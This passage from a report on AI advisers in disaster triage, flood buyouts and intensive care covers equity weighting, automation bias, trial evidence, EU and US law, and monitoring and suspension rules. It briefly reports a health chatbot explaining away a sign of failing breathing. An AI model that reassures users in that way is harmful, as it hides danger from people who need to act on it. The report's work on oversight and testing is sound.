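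Equity weights adjust for the fact that a dollar usually matters more to a poor household. A common formula is

weight = (average income / household income)^η,

where η sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If η is 0, everyone has the same weight. If η is 1, halving a household's income doubles its weight. With an average income of $80,000, the results are:

| | Poorer household | Richer household |
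|---|---|---|
| Damage avoided | $120,000 | $300,000 |
| Weight when η is 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Weighted benefit | $240,000 | $150,000 |

The council should now protect the poorer family. The recommendation changes at an η of about 0.66, so a council that prefers 0.5 would still protect the richer family. An adviser should report this break-even value, because choosing η is a value judgment that the council has to defend.

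Some economists object that governments should choose the projects with the largest total benefit and help poor people separately, through taxes and payments. Protecting the richer family avoids $180,000 more damage, which could pay for generous compensation to the poorer family. This is a good argument if someone pays the compensation. Otherwise, the poorer family loses its home and gets nothing from the larger total benefit.

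Equity weights need more care when the council is buying homes instead of protecting them. With $3 million, it can buy 20 homes at $150,000 each or five at $600,000. An adviser that tries to move as many households as possible will already target cheap homes, and extra weight for poor households will make it target them more. That helps families who want to leave, but where families would rather stay, a rule meant to be fair could break up their neighbourhood while richer streets get a wall. The adviser should count what people would lose by moving, and compare buyouts with protection for the same households.

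Weights also can't correct for losses that nobody recorded. If the records count only houses, a tenant's loss is zero, and doubling its weight leaves it at zero. The adviser has to count a tenant's belongings, moving costs and higher rent before any weight can make a difference.

### What an adviser can do, and how it can go wrong

Finding homes at risk is probably the most useful thing an AI adviser can do. Mach and colleagues cite an estimate that 41 million Americans live where the chance of flooding is at least 1% each year, compared with 13 million according to FEMA's maps. An adviser that relied on FEMA's maps alone could miss about two-thirds of these people.

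Developers shouldn't train the system to imitate past buyouts. Mach and colleagues built a model to identify which counties had used buyouts, and it misclassified 40% of the counties that had. Its most important factors were total flood damage in dollars, population and population density. A system trained on those patterns would tend to recommend buyouts in populous places with expensive property and miss small counties that never had the staff to apply.

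An adviser could also help with timing. After a flood, owners have to decide within months whether to repair, while a buyout can take years. The headline of Hendersonville Lightning's *Why did FEMA OK purchase and demolition of repaired, inhabited homes?* shows one possible result. In Ruidoso, one owner shovelled out mud, sprayed bleach and built a six-foot flood wall, but another flood undid the work. An adviser could help a county identify likely sellers and prepare their paperwork before the next flood, so that offers arrive before people spend their savings on repairs.

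The adviser could also compare packages from the household's point of view. Suppose an owner receives the house's pre-flood value of $180,000 but still owes $90,000 on it. If a similar house on safe ground costs $260,000, the owner would have $90,000 left after repaying the old loan and would need a new one of $170,000, almost twice as large. A retired owner might not get such a loan. Hino told High Country News that for poorer households, "just being handed a check is not enough". The adviser could show how the result changes with a larger grant, a cheaper plot or help with moving the existing house.

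An adviser that ranks homes one at a time will tend to recommend scattered purchases. Suppose a council can buy 20 homes. The 20 at greatest risk are on different streets, and each suffers an average of $10,000 in flood damage a year. Two other streets have ten homes each, and the average damage there is $8,000 per home a year. The council spends $60,000 a year on roads and water for each street, and it can stop only when everyone on that street has left.

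| Purchase | Damage avoided per year | Services saved per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 homes at greatest risk | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| All homes on two streets | $160,000 | $120,000 | $280,000 |
| Nine homes on each of the two streets, plus two high-risk homes elsewhere | $164,000 | $0 | $164,000 |

Clearing whole streets is best if everyone agrees, but a single refusal on each street makes it worse than buying scattered homes. In the table, each person who stays costs the council $60,000 a year, which is why voluntary buyouts can become coercive. Before making offers, the council could survey each street anonymously and buy there only if nearly everyone wants to leave. The adviser shouldn't produce a list of people blocking a plan.

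Publishing a ranking can also harm the people on it. Suppose a house is worth $200,000, but buyers will pay only $140,000 once the council announces that its street is first in line for retreat. If the council offers the new market price, the owner loses $60,000 because of the announcement. Keeping the risk secret would protect the owner but leave the next buyer with a house they didn't know was at risk. A council can avoid both problems by publishing the flood risk and promising to pay the value from before the announcement. Ruidoso's programme similarly pays the value from before the disaster.

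Missing data can hide renters even from a careful adviser. Mach and colleagues' data covers 43,633 properties, but the type of residency is missing for more than half of them. Rentals make up 11% of the properties with an entry, while the 2,217 recorded rentals are only 5% of all properties. Software that treats a blank as "owner-occupied" would report the 5% figure, and the council might budget too little for tenants.

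### Does planning for retreat cause decline?

Opponents of retreat often argue that a plan to leave destroys a community before flooding does. This is plausible. Suppose a village's water system costs $100,000 a year, shared equally by 100 households at $1,000 each. If a retreat plan persuades 30 households to leave early, the rest must pay about $1,430 each. Some of them may then leave too, raising the bill again. Shops and schools can also close as people leave. The council may then cite the empty houses as proof that its forecast was right, much as a hospital might cite the deaths of patients from whom it withdrew care because it expected them to die.

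But refusing to plan doesn't remove the hazard. Streep and Yar (2026) found in *Town Leaders Chided Residents for Warning of Flash Floods* that officials in Ruidoso knew of the flood danger but kept promoting the town to tourists and criticised residents who posted warnings. Federal officials had suggested moving parts of the town away from the river. The flood of July 2025 swept away two children from a visiting family. Silence left visitors unaware of the risk, and it didn't save the local economy. A state legislator estimates that the town has lost more than $100 million in tourism revenue since the floods.

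Ruidoso is only one town, and its warnings were about floods rather than a plan to leave, so it can't show how much decline a retreat plan causes. Some fall in prices after an announcement is reasonable, because the old prices didn't reflect a real danger. But a council can prevent the part of the decline that comes from uncertainty and withdrawn services. It could promise to maintain roads, water and schools until a stated date or water level is reached, and ask the state to cover the bills of households that leave. It also needs a plan for the vacated land, since neglected plots make a street look abandoned and, in wildfire country, can add to the fire danger.

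An adviser can help measure a plan's effect on the places it names by comparing prices, repairs and departures there with those in similar places that face the same hazard but have no plan. If the named places decline faster, the plan is probably causing some of the loss, and the council should compensate the people who live there.

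## Presenting the advice to the people who decide

An AI adviser's correct forecast that a street will collapse can still do harm if the council misreads it or a family first learns of it from a demolition notice. How advice is presented also affects how hard people think before they decide.

### One recommendation, a shortlist or an alert

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested three forms of advice on 228 American critical care physicians. Each physician chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for up to six complicated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Some saw the treatment that an AI system rated best, some saw its top two or three, and others saw the one to three it rated worst. Everyone also handled one case without advice. Five sepsis experts had rated all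 the possible treatments beforehand.

| Advice shown | Best-rated choices | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Shortlist to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Treatments to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The system was weak on these hard cases, yet the physicians who saw its single recommendation did best. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar treatment that was frequently better. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." The shortlist drew physicians towards the listed treatments, good or bad, and the list of treatments to avoid put them off some good ones. None of the three forms differed significantly from no advice. The only firm result is that a single recommendation worked better than a list of treatments to avoid. Hospitals should still hesitate to ask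 an adviser for a list of patients not to treat.

A recommendation may also make later decisions worse. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, from INSEAD and the University of Pennsylvania, studied about 300 chess players from 55 countries. In some games, an AI tool revealed the best move at critical moments, and in others it only told players that the moment was critical. Players who were shown the best move did better on that move but made more mistakes and took longer on the moves after it. The alert helped less at first but improved the later moves too. Both were better than no help. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a revealed move from an alert alone, while weaker players needed more guidance.

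When an adviser tells a medic at a disaster to evacuate one casualty, the medic still has to look after the others. An experienced medic may do better with a prompt such as "recheck casualty 14" than with an instruction to evacuate, though a new medic may need the instruction.

The best next step also depends on what the person can do afterwards. Suppose one operation saves 70% of patients with expert aftercare and 40% without it, while a simpler one saves 55% either way. An adviser should recommend the simpler operation to a team that can't provide expert aftercare. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to chess. The system suggested the move it estimated would lead to the best result if the player continued at their usual standard. In 600 games by 20 people, its suggestions helped low- and mid-skill players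 significantly, and for strong players they worked as well as a top chess engine's.

An AI adviser should stay silent when its advice is likely to be worth less than the time needed to consider it. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) point out that advice can improve an expert's decision only by contradicting it, and that experts spend time resolving contradictions. Suppose an adviser is right in 70% of its disagreements with a doctor, who accepts half of its objections whether they are right or wrong. If a correct decision is worth 10 units more than a wrong one, an objection gains 0.5 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) = 2 units on average. If discussing it takes a minute that is worth 3 units to the next patient, the adviser should not raise it. Wolczynski and colleagues tested their method mainly in simulations, but it is easy to believe that such discussions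 would take time other patients need in a full emergency department.

For a single yes-or-no question, a probability is a good default. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people judge whether statements were true with help from an AI fact-checker. When people had to make every decision, they were most accurate if they saw the AI's full probability. A three-level signal, like a traffic light, did about as well. People gave the AI too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment.

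These experiments all had answers that experts or a database could mark as right. A council choosing whether to save graves or turtle nests has no such answer, so the success of single recommendations among physicians is weak evidence that they would suit the council. The council needs a short list of plans, with what each would save and lose. If it also wants a recommendation, the adviser should state which priority the recommendation is based on.

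### Automation bias under time pressure

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. People could become just as likely to accept wrong advice from a system that has been right every day for months.

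Time pressure can make the errors people make after wrong AI advice larger. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI help. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but they abandoned correct judgments after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. They did not do this more often under a time limit, but their resulting estimates were further from the truth.

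In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 trauma clinicians listened to reports on injured children and decided, under a countdown, who needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They worked sometimes without AI, sometimes with a display that summarised the findings, and sometimes with one that also gave a recommendation, which was right 75% of the time. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as without AI. The summary alone made no significant difference.

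The recommendations themselves may have added little, even though that result seems to favour them. In about a third of the decisions, the clinician had finished the case before the recommendation appeared. Among answers clinicians settled while still listening, 64% were correct in cases where a recommendation was due to follow and 55% in cases with only a summary, although the two displays were the same up to that point. The experiment does show that advice for emergencies has to arrive early, even if it is provisional.

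Showing advice early also risks making people rely on it too much. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026) cites findings that people rely more on an AI system when they have had little time to look at the problem first, and follow it less blindly when they have enough time afterwards. One remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), participants saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own. They kept 84% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, but also 41% of their wrong answers when the advice was right. Overall accuracy was no better than with other ways of showing the advice.

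Unlike an intensive-care doctor, a responder with 30 seconds to decide usually doesn't have time to record a first judgment. For the responder, training matters more than the display and should include cases where the adviser is wrong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises military commanders to decide in advance when and where their units may use such systems.

The advice should also list the information the AI did not have. An INSEAD working paper, *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, reports that radiologists who saw AI predictions made worse use of patients' histories, which the algorithm did not have. A line such as "this forecast does not include the patient's usual level of speech" might remind the doctor to ask about it.

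### Two reports of a trial on cancer care

Most evidence on AI advice comes from written cases, but a randomised trial at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether forecasts of death could change the care of real patients. Doctors tend to overestimate how long people with advanced cancer will live, and most of these patients die without a recorded conversation about what they want from the time they have left.

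*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in nine cancer clinics with 78 clinicians, all trained to hold these conversations. The clinics started the programme in groups, in random order, so that researchers could compare clinics that had started with those still waiting. Every week an algorithm estimated each patient's chance of dying within 180 days. Clinicians got an email comparing their number of conversations with their colleagues', and a list of up to six patients due the next week whose estimated risk was at least 10%. On the morning of the visit they got a text reminder, unless they had opted out. The list described the patients as people "who may benefit" from a conversation and left treatment decisions to the doctor.

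After 16 weeks, the share of visits with high-risk patients that led to a recorded conversation had risen from 3.6% to 15.2%. In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) followed the same trial to 40 weeks and 20,506 patients.

| Outcome | Usual care | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, visits with high-risk patients | 3.4% | 13.5% |
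| Conversations, visits with other patients | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Hospice care before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |

Only the first three changes were statistically significant. The rise in conversations is convincing. The fall in late cancer drugs is less certain, because only 24 patients in the usual-care group had received them, and the estimated fall in the odds is about 30% from the raw figures but 75% after adjusting for clinic and date. Among the high-risk patients alone, the fall was not quite significant. Nobody measured whether patients were less distressed or got the care they wanted.

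The effect of the forecasts in the trial also can't be separated from that of the emails and reminders. A later trial at the same health system, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024), kept the reminders for all 4,450 patients and tested two additions: comparing clinicians with their colleagues and sending patients a short questionnaire. Each made almost no difference alone, but together they raised the share of patients with a recorded conversation from 11.2% to 14.1%. Aggressive care near death did not change significantly.

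Even so, the Pennsylvania programme used a forecast well. Only 35% of the patients it flagged as high-risk had died by the end of follow-up, so the flag would have been a terrible reason to stop treatment. It did justify asking patients what they wanted. A 10% threshold implies that a missed conversation is nine times as bad as an unnecessary one, which seems fair because a conversation takes little time and nobody has to undo it. Few other systems have been shown to change care. *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care*, a 2026 review, found three randomised trials with better results than usual care, but studies of prediction models rarely showed any change.

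### Who carries the decision

Clinicians feel moral distress when they have to take part in something they believe is wrong, or can't do what they believe is right. An agreed rule and a recorded forecast could ease this distress, because doctors would no longer have to invent a standard alone. But they could also shift the distress to families and nurses. If a doctor tells a family that "the system ranked him fourth", the family has nobody to question, and a nurse may have to disconnect a ventilator because of a decision that no one in the room made. The experiments described here did not measure moral distress, so it isn't clear which effect is larger.

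The public may not want machines in these decisions at all. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, found that people disliked machines making moral choices in medicine, law, war and driving, even when the outcome was good. Limiting the machine to advice seemed a promising way to reduce this aversion, but the aversion was hard to eliminate. Those studies predate modern chatbots, and at least one participant in the Canadian deliberation on triage wanted to leave the choice to AI. Still, a hospital that uses an AI adviser should tell patients about it before a crisis.

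Decisions about irreversible loss need a person in charge to apply values, answer for the result and notice when the rule doesn't fit. Accuracy alone is a weak reason to keep a person in charge. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the best design let the AI decide the cases it was confident about, and giving people its predictions on the rest added almost nothing.

The person who decides needs time, information and the freedom to disagree. If an adviser makes 60 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes three minutes, one reviewer can check 20 of them and signs the other 40 without a proper check. A high rate of agreement could mean that the adviser is good or that nobody is checking. But if an audit finds errors in 10% of recommendations and the reviewer overrides only 2%, at least 8% of all cases went through with an error. Where nobody has time to check, as at a roadside, the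 institution should admit that it has delegated the decision to a rule and take responsibility for that rule.

A sign-off can also be meaningless if the clinician is afraid to disagree with the system. Some clinicians in Mastrianni and colleagues' study worried that they would lose their team's trust or face legal trouble if they overrode it, and a junior surgeon expected to be afraid to contradict it. A hospital can promise to defend doctors who record a reason for departing from the advice. It should also tell them that following the advice doesn't excuse ignoring an obvious error. Legal duties of oversight may require more than these assurances and warnings.

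### Telling people what they will lose

Suppose a man won't get a ventilator. His doctor could tell the family that he would have about a 15% chance of surviving on one, that the true figure could be from 8% to 25%, and that five patients need the two machines. The doctor would explain that the hospital gives ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, and that the man's age and job played no part. The doctor could add that he will still have oxygen, medicine for breathlessness and someone beside him, that a second doctor is checking the facts now, and that staff will look at his case again this evening.

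A patient's family should be able to correct an error before the hospital acts on it. They may know, for example, that he could not speak even before he fell ill. A complaint about the policy itself needs a public body and more time. An appeal that starts after a death or a demolition can lead to an apology or compensation, but it can't restore what the person lost.

In Takvorian and colleagues' trial, 88% of the patients who answered the questionnaire wanted "all the details" from their care team, but 62% were also willing to go through "everything" for a chance to live longer. So honest conversations won't always lead to less treatment, and an adviser shouldn't count a patient's choice to continue treatment as a failure.

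Doctors soften bad news partly because they fear taking away hope, and language models can be too reassuring as well. In the asthma case described earlier, ChatGPT Health's reply mentioned a sign of failing breathing and then explained it away. Models can also exaggerate danger when the user wants drama. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) describes a local emergency manager in Alabama who, in October 2026, asked a chatbot for a graphic because he wanted people to take a hurricane seriously. An emergency-management expert told Bittle that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do", but the graphic was wrong about the weather. Most agencies don't permit such use, though experts think it is already widespread.

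Banning these tools altogether would have a downside, because alerts written by officials are often full of jargon and missing important facts. A safer method is to give the model an approved forecast and ask only for plainer wording. An official then compares every place, time and number with the original. The official should also check for lost meaning, because a family may decide to stay if "a 30% chance of collapse this winter" becomes "some risk this winter".

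### A specimen for a coastal street

The advice below is for an invented street of 12 houses. Five stand in the front row, 30 feet from the eroding edge, and seven in the back row, 120 feet from it.

| | Advice to the council, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Rehouse the front row now, for the winter at least. Offer to buy or move those five houses by June. Leave the back row in place and measure the beach monthly. |
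| Forecast | A 20% chance that a storm destroys at least one front-row house this winter. Without a storm, the sea reaches the front row in 2 to 3 years and the back row in 8 to 12. |
| Range | The winter risk could be 10% to 35%. The dates assume that the beach loses 10 to 15 feet a year. |
| Priorities used | The council set these in public in May. Nobody sleeps in a house that one storm could destroy. After that, keep neighbours together, then limit the cost. Tenants count equally with owners. |
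| Cost | Up to $1.93 million, if all five owners sell at $350,000 and demolition costs $36,000 a house. The grant may come late or never. The council would then have to pay for the winter housing itself. |
| If the council does nothing | Families stay in danger. Owners with flood insurance are paid only after a collapse, tenants may get nothing, and debris spreads along the beach. |
| What would change the advice | If the edge comes within 75 feet of the back row, start planning its move, because a buyout can take five years and the sea could cover 75 feet in that time. If the beach loses less than 6 feet a year for two years, recalculate all dates. |
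| Irreversible steps | Demolition, and any sale that requires the land to stay empty. Take neither until the owner has had the chance to move the house. The option on five inland plots expires on 1 March. |
| Dissenting view | Some residents and one engineer expect a repaired groin to cut erosion to 5 feet a year. The front row would then have 6 years and the back row 24, and buying now would break up the street too soon. The adviser can't settle this. It would not change the advice for this winter, because one storm could still destroy the front row. |
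| Not included | Family ties between households, the residents' health, and what the street means to them. Ask before voting. |
| Decision and appeal | The council votes on 12 January, and its chair signs the reasons. Any resident can correct a fact before then. An independent panel hears appeals before any sale or demolition. |

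## Testing, approving and monitoring the system

A hospital that uses an AI adviser to help ration ventilators can't tell from its own records whether the adviser chose well, because it can count how many refused patients died but not how many of them would have lived on a ventilator. Coastal forecasts are easier to check, since a council that clears a street can still measure when the sea reaches the empty plots.

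### What would have happened to the people refused

Developers can partly fill this gap by replaying a past crisis in which everyone got treatment, as in the New York simulation. But they must then assume that ventilators will help patients in the next crisis as much as they did in the last one. That is doubtful in a real shortage, when nurses may also have far more patients than usual. Developers also can't tell from a replay which ventilated patients would have survived on an oxygen mask instead.

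A hospital can also use ties to learn how much ventilators help. If two patients have equal claims and staff draw lots, chance alone decides who gets the ventilator, so a difference in survival between winners and losers shows the ventilator's effect. This works if staff obey every draw. The result applies only to the kind of patient who tied, so the hospital learns little about the patients the adviser ranked last. Reserving a few ventilators for a lottery among all patients would provide that evidence, but might lose some lives that the ranking would have saved.

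A third remedy is to change what the score predicts. Most risk scores estimate what will happen if nobody intervenes. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, propose scoring people on what would happen both with and without the intervention. For a ventilator, this gives four groups:

| | Would live with a ventilator | Would die with a ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Would live without one | Doesn't need it | The ventilator causes the death |
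| Would die without one | The ventilator saves the patient | Dies either way |

An ordinary risk score lumps together everyone in the bottom row, although a ventilator helps only half of the groups in it.

Nobody can observe the same patient with and without a ventilator, so the number of patients that ventilators save or kill stays uncertain. If 50% of patients die without ventilators and 30% die with them, the machines might save 20% and kill nobody, or they might save 50% and kill 30%. Imai and colleagues show that a hospital can still use data to measure how good a decision rule is, provided that it values each decision by adding one term for the outcome that happened and another for the outcome that the other choice would have produced. A hospital that gives extra weight to deaths caused by the treatment can't use this method, because it needs to know how many patients would die with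 a ventilator but survive without one.

The method also assumes that the records contain everything the decision-maker considered, and that every kind of person sometimes gets each decision. Imai and colleagues applied it to about 7,000 arrest cases in Utah, where judges chose between releasing people and setting cash bail. The first assumption is plausible there, because the judges saw only an affidavit and a risk assessment, and the researchers had both. It is less plausible in intensive care, where doctors also see the patient. If doctors refuse ventilators to people who look worse than their test results suggest, the treated patients will have been healthier than the records show, and the score will overstate the benefit of ventilators. In preliminary results, using the new score led to more lenient recommendations than using a risk score, but nobody has shown that it works in medicine.

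The Utah study's design may be more useful to hospitals than its score. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the risk assessment, so they could compare judges with and without it even if the records were incomplete. A hospital could do the same with an AI adviser. In a shortage, though, giving one patient a bed because of the AI's advice may deprive someone in the comparison group of one, so randomising whole days or whole hospitals would be better.

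### How many patients a claim of safety needs

The New York rule took ventilators from people of whom 44.4% had survived and gave them to people of whom 34.8% had survived. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly this many patients in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.444 and p₂ = 0.348, n is about 400 per group, or 800 patients in all. The simulated crisis involved only 674 patients, and about 164 of them lost out. Most single crises will involve even fewer. Halving the gap between p₁ and p₂ would roughly quadruple the number of patients needed.

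A test with 100 patients in each group would miss a fault this large about seven times in ten. Even if 40% of the patients in each group survived, the true survival rates could still differ by about 14 percentage points in either direction. A finding of "no significant difference" from a test this size is therefore poor evidence that an adviser is safe. A supplier should report the largest harm consistent with its data, and hospitals should agree before a crisis to pool their records.

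Lotteries need far fewer patients, because a ventilator makes a much bigger difference than a slightly better ranking. If 40% of winners and 10% of losers survive, about 30 patients in each group are enough to detect the difference. A hospital could therefore learn that ventilators help its tied patients long before it learns whether the adviser ranks everyone else correctly.

### The rest of the test plan

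The next tests need only computing time and old records, so they should come before any test that involves staff or patients.

| Test | How to run it | The adviser fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Range of priorities | Use the same cases with cost ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, and with every allocation rule the hospital might adopt | Its advice moves less than the stated priorities require |
| Errors by group | Compare death rates among people with the same forecast | One group consistently does better than its forecasts |
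| Shifted conditions | Keep a whole hospital, year or disaster out of the training data | It does worse there than the existing rule |
| Missing data | Delete the results most likely to be late in a crisis | A patient's priority rises because a bad result has gone |
| Rewording | Change the order, labels and phrasing but none of the facts | Different people get treatment |

The group test needs more cases than developers often expect. A sample of 400 patients might include 40 emergencies, six of them in patients from a minority that makes up 15% of the sample. If the adviser catches all six, its true miss rate for that group could still be as high as 39%. Testers therefore have to find extra cases from small groups. They also need to know which patients belong to those groups, which privacy law can make difficult. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now allows suppliers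 and users of AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data won't work, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

Testing the system on an entire surge left out of the training data comes closer to the conditions of the next crisis than testing it on a random tenth of the patients. The random tenth isn't enough to show how the system handles changed conditions. Those patients had the same doctors, disease and shortage as the training patients, so the system will look better than it is.

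Even a small failure rate on the rewording test matters when an adviser makes many recommendations. If 3% of its answers depend on phrasing and it makes 60 recommendations an hour, different wording would have reversed about two of them every hour.

### Drills and simulations

An adviser that passes these tests can run through an ordinary winter surge with nobody acting on its output. Then the hospital should hold drills with the people who will use it, including at night and with staff missing. Organisers can plant wrong recommendations and count how many the staff catch. If they catch 12 of 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so one drill gives only a rough estimate. Drills should also include a power cut and a family that disputes a fact.

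Some disasters are too large or dangerous to rehearse, and one substitute is to simulate the people involved. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) spent 16 months building such a simulation with a university's emergency planners. In their first version, 100 agents run by a language model spread rumours online during a lockdown. The planners doubted its value because nobody could compare it with real rumours, many of which spread in private channels. The team then switched to simulating an evacuation of the graduation ceremony, which takes place every year and can be observed directly.

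By April 2025, the simulation had 3,000 agents and showed crowds colliding well before they reached the exits. The planners used recordings of it to train volunteers. When the researchers watched the real ceremony in May, they found that more than half the crowd were family and friends, and that the worst congestion came from students trying to find them. Until then, the simulated crowd had included only students on their own, so the volunteers had trained with a model that left out most of the people they would be guiding.

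The final version had 13,000 agents, including families. GPT-4.1 chose the agents' actions and wrote their messages, while ordinary software moved them around the stadium. Moving the volunteers, which the planners had expected to help, made little difference in a simulated storm. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%. The planners decided to train volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones, and to use different procedures for different emergencies. The proposal to open the exit went to a formal feasibility review.

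This is a real effect on practice, but it doesn't show that the simulation predicts emergencies. Three planners judged that it matched a normal ceremony, where nobody was afraid. Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, argues that policymakers should use such simulations to explore possibilities rather than to get answers, but accepts that exploring can also create false confidence. A planner can reasonably use one to find a forgotten exit or a missing group of people. The 23% figure needs to be checked with people walking through the real gate.

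### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes systems that triage emergency patients, rank emergency calls or dispatch ambulances as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy and allow for human oversight, among other duties. A 2026 regulation postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of those standards has appeared so far.

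| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The date for an adviser depends on what it does. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists emergency-department software that prioritises patients without assessing them clinically as an Annex III system. Software that does assess them clinically may be a medical device. Draft Commission guidelines, quoted in Eglovitch's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (2026), put triage devices that need outside approval under the product rules. An adviser that forecasts survival in intensive care would therefore probably fall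 under the 2028 date, but Europe's medical device law already applies to it.

General flood forecasting and training simulations fall outside the emergency category. A display that shows where casualties are, without ranking them, is exempt from the high-risk duties. The Commission treats software that ranks applicants for social housing as high-risk, so a tool that ranks households for public rehousing is probably high-risk too.

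The duties don't apply to a system that reaches the market before they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly or it is meant for use by public authorities. This gives suppliers a reason not to update old models, even though a decision support system needs updating as treatments improve. Private hospitals should therefore require updates in their contracts with suppliers.

Hospitals that use high-risk systems will have their own duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists competent human oversight, monitoring, informing the people affected and keeping logs for at least six months. The German engineering association VDE explains that if the system appears to endanger people, the hospital must stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities.

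In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical software as a device unless it meets the conditions in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals. Software that shows a triage committee the reasons for its recommendations might be exempt. Software that gives a responder an answer in seconds, or that works from a heart monitor's signal, probably wouldn't be.

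A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act required health providers that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Section 504's ban on biased treatment decisions applies whether or not software was involved. Hospitals should check the current text of both rules. Councils that use federal money for buyouts must comply with Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin.

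These rules leave open who pays when advice causes harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim from the maker of a defective AI system without proving negligence. Courts can presume that the defect caused the harm in some technically complex cases, but the claimant normally has to show it. That is hard when the patient had only a 15% chance of surviving even with a ventilator.

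In the United States, liability depends mainly on state law. A family would usually sue the doctor or hospital for negligence, though some states limit such claims in a declared emergency. Courts have decided few cases about AI advice. The hospital and the supplier should agree in writing who pays if the forecast was wrong, if staff ignored a warning, or if the hospital chose a bad cost ratio.

### Monitoring, suspension and expiry

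For each recommendation, the hospital should log the adviser's version, the data it used, the priorities and resources it assumed, its forecast, the human decision, and the reason if that decision differed from the recommendation. It should add the outcome later, including for refused patients. Six months is too short to keep these logs, because lawsuits, appeals and buyouts can take years.

Someone outside the treating team should review the log every day during a crisis. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that proof of oversight consists of a named reviewer with the authority to act, a trigger for intervening, a route for passing on problems, and a record of what happened. It warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight.

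The hospital should set those triggers in advance. Suppose the adviser gives 50 patients on ventilators an average survival chance of 60%. If that estimate is right, about 30 should live, and the number will usually fall between 23 and 37. A result outside that range should lead to a review rather than automatic suspension, because a hospital that checks ten such groups has about a one in four chance of at least one false alarm. Fewer than 20 survivors, or more than 40, would justify suspending the adviser at once. Reviewers should count survivors at a fixed time, such as 30 days, because patients who die early would otherwise distort the figures.

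An unexpectedly high number of survivors is as serious as an unexpectedly low one. If 42 of the 50 patients live, the adviser's survival estimates have been too low, and other patients may have gone without ventilators because of the same error. Suspending the system is realistic only if staff have practised a simpler rule that they can apply on paper.

Crisis rules also need clear conditions for ending. A hospital might activate them when 95% of its ventilators are in use and end them when the figure falls below 85%, so that they don't switch on and off every day. They should also lapse after 14 days unless a named official renews them and publishes the reason. When they end, staff should first reassess the surviving patients who were refused treatment under them. The adviser's approval should also lapse whenever its model, the disease or the standard treatment changes.

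An outside reviewer with one day at the hospital could ask:

- Who set the priorities, and does the adviser follow them at extreme cost ratios?
- What does the hospital assume about the people it refused, and why?
- How large a harm can the tests not rule out, overall and for the smallest group?
- Did the test cases come from a different crisis than the training data?
- How many planted errors did staff catch in the last night drill?
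- Who could suspend the adviser tonight, and what would staff use instead?
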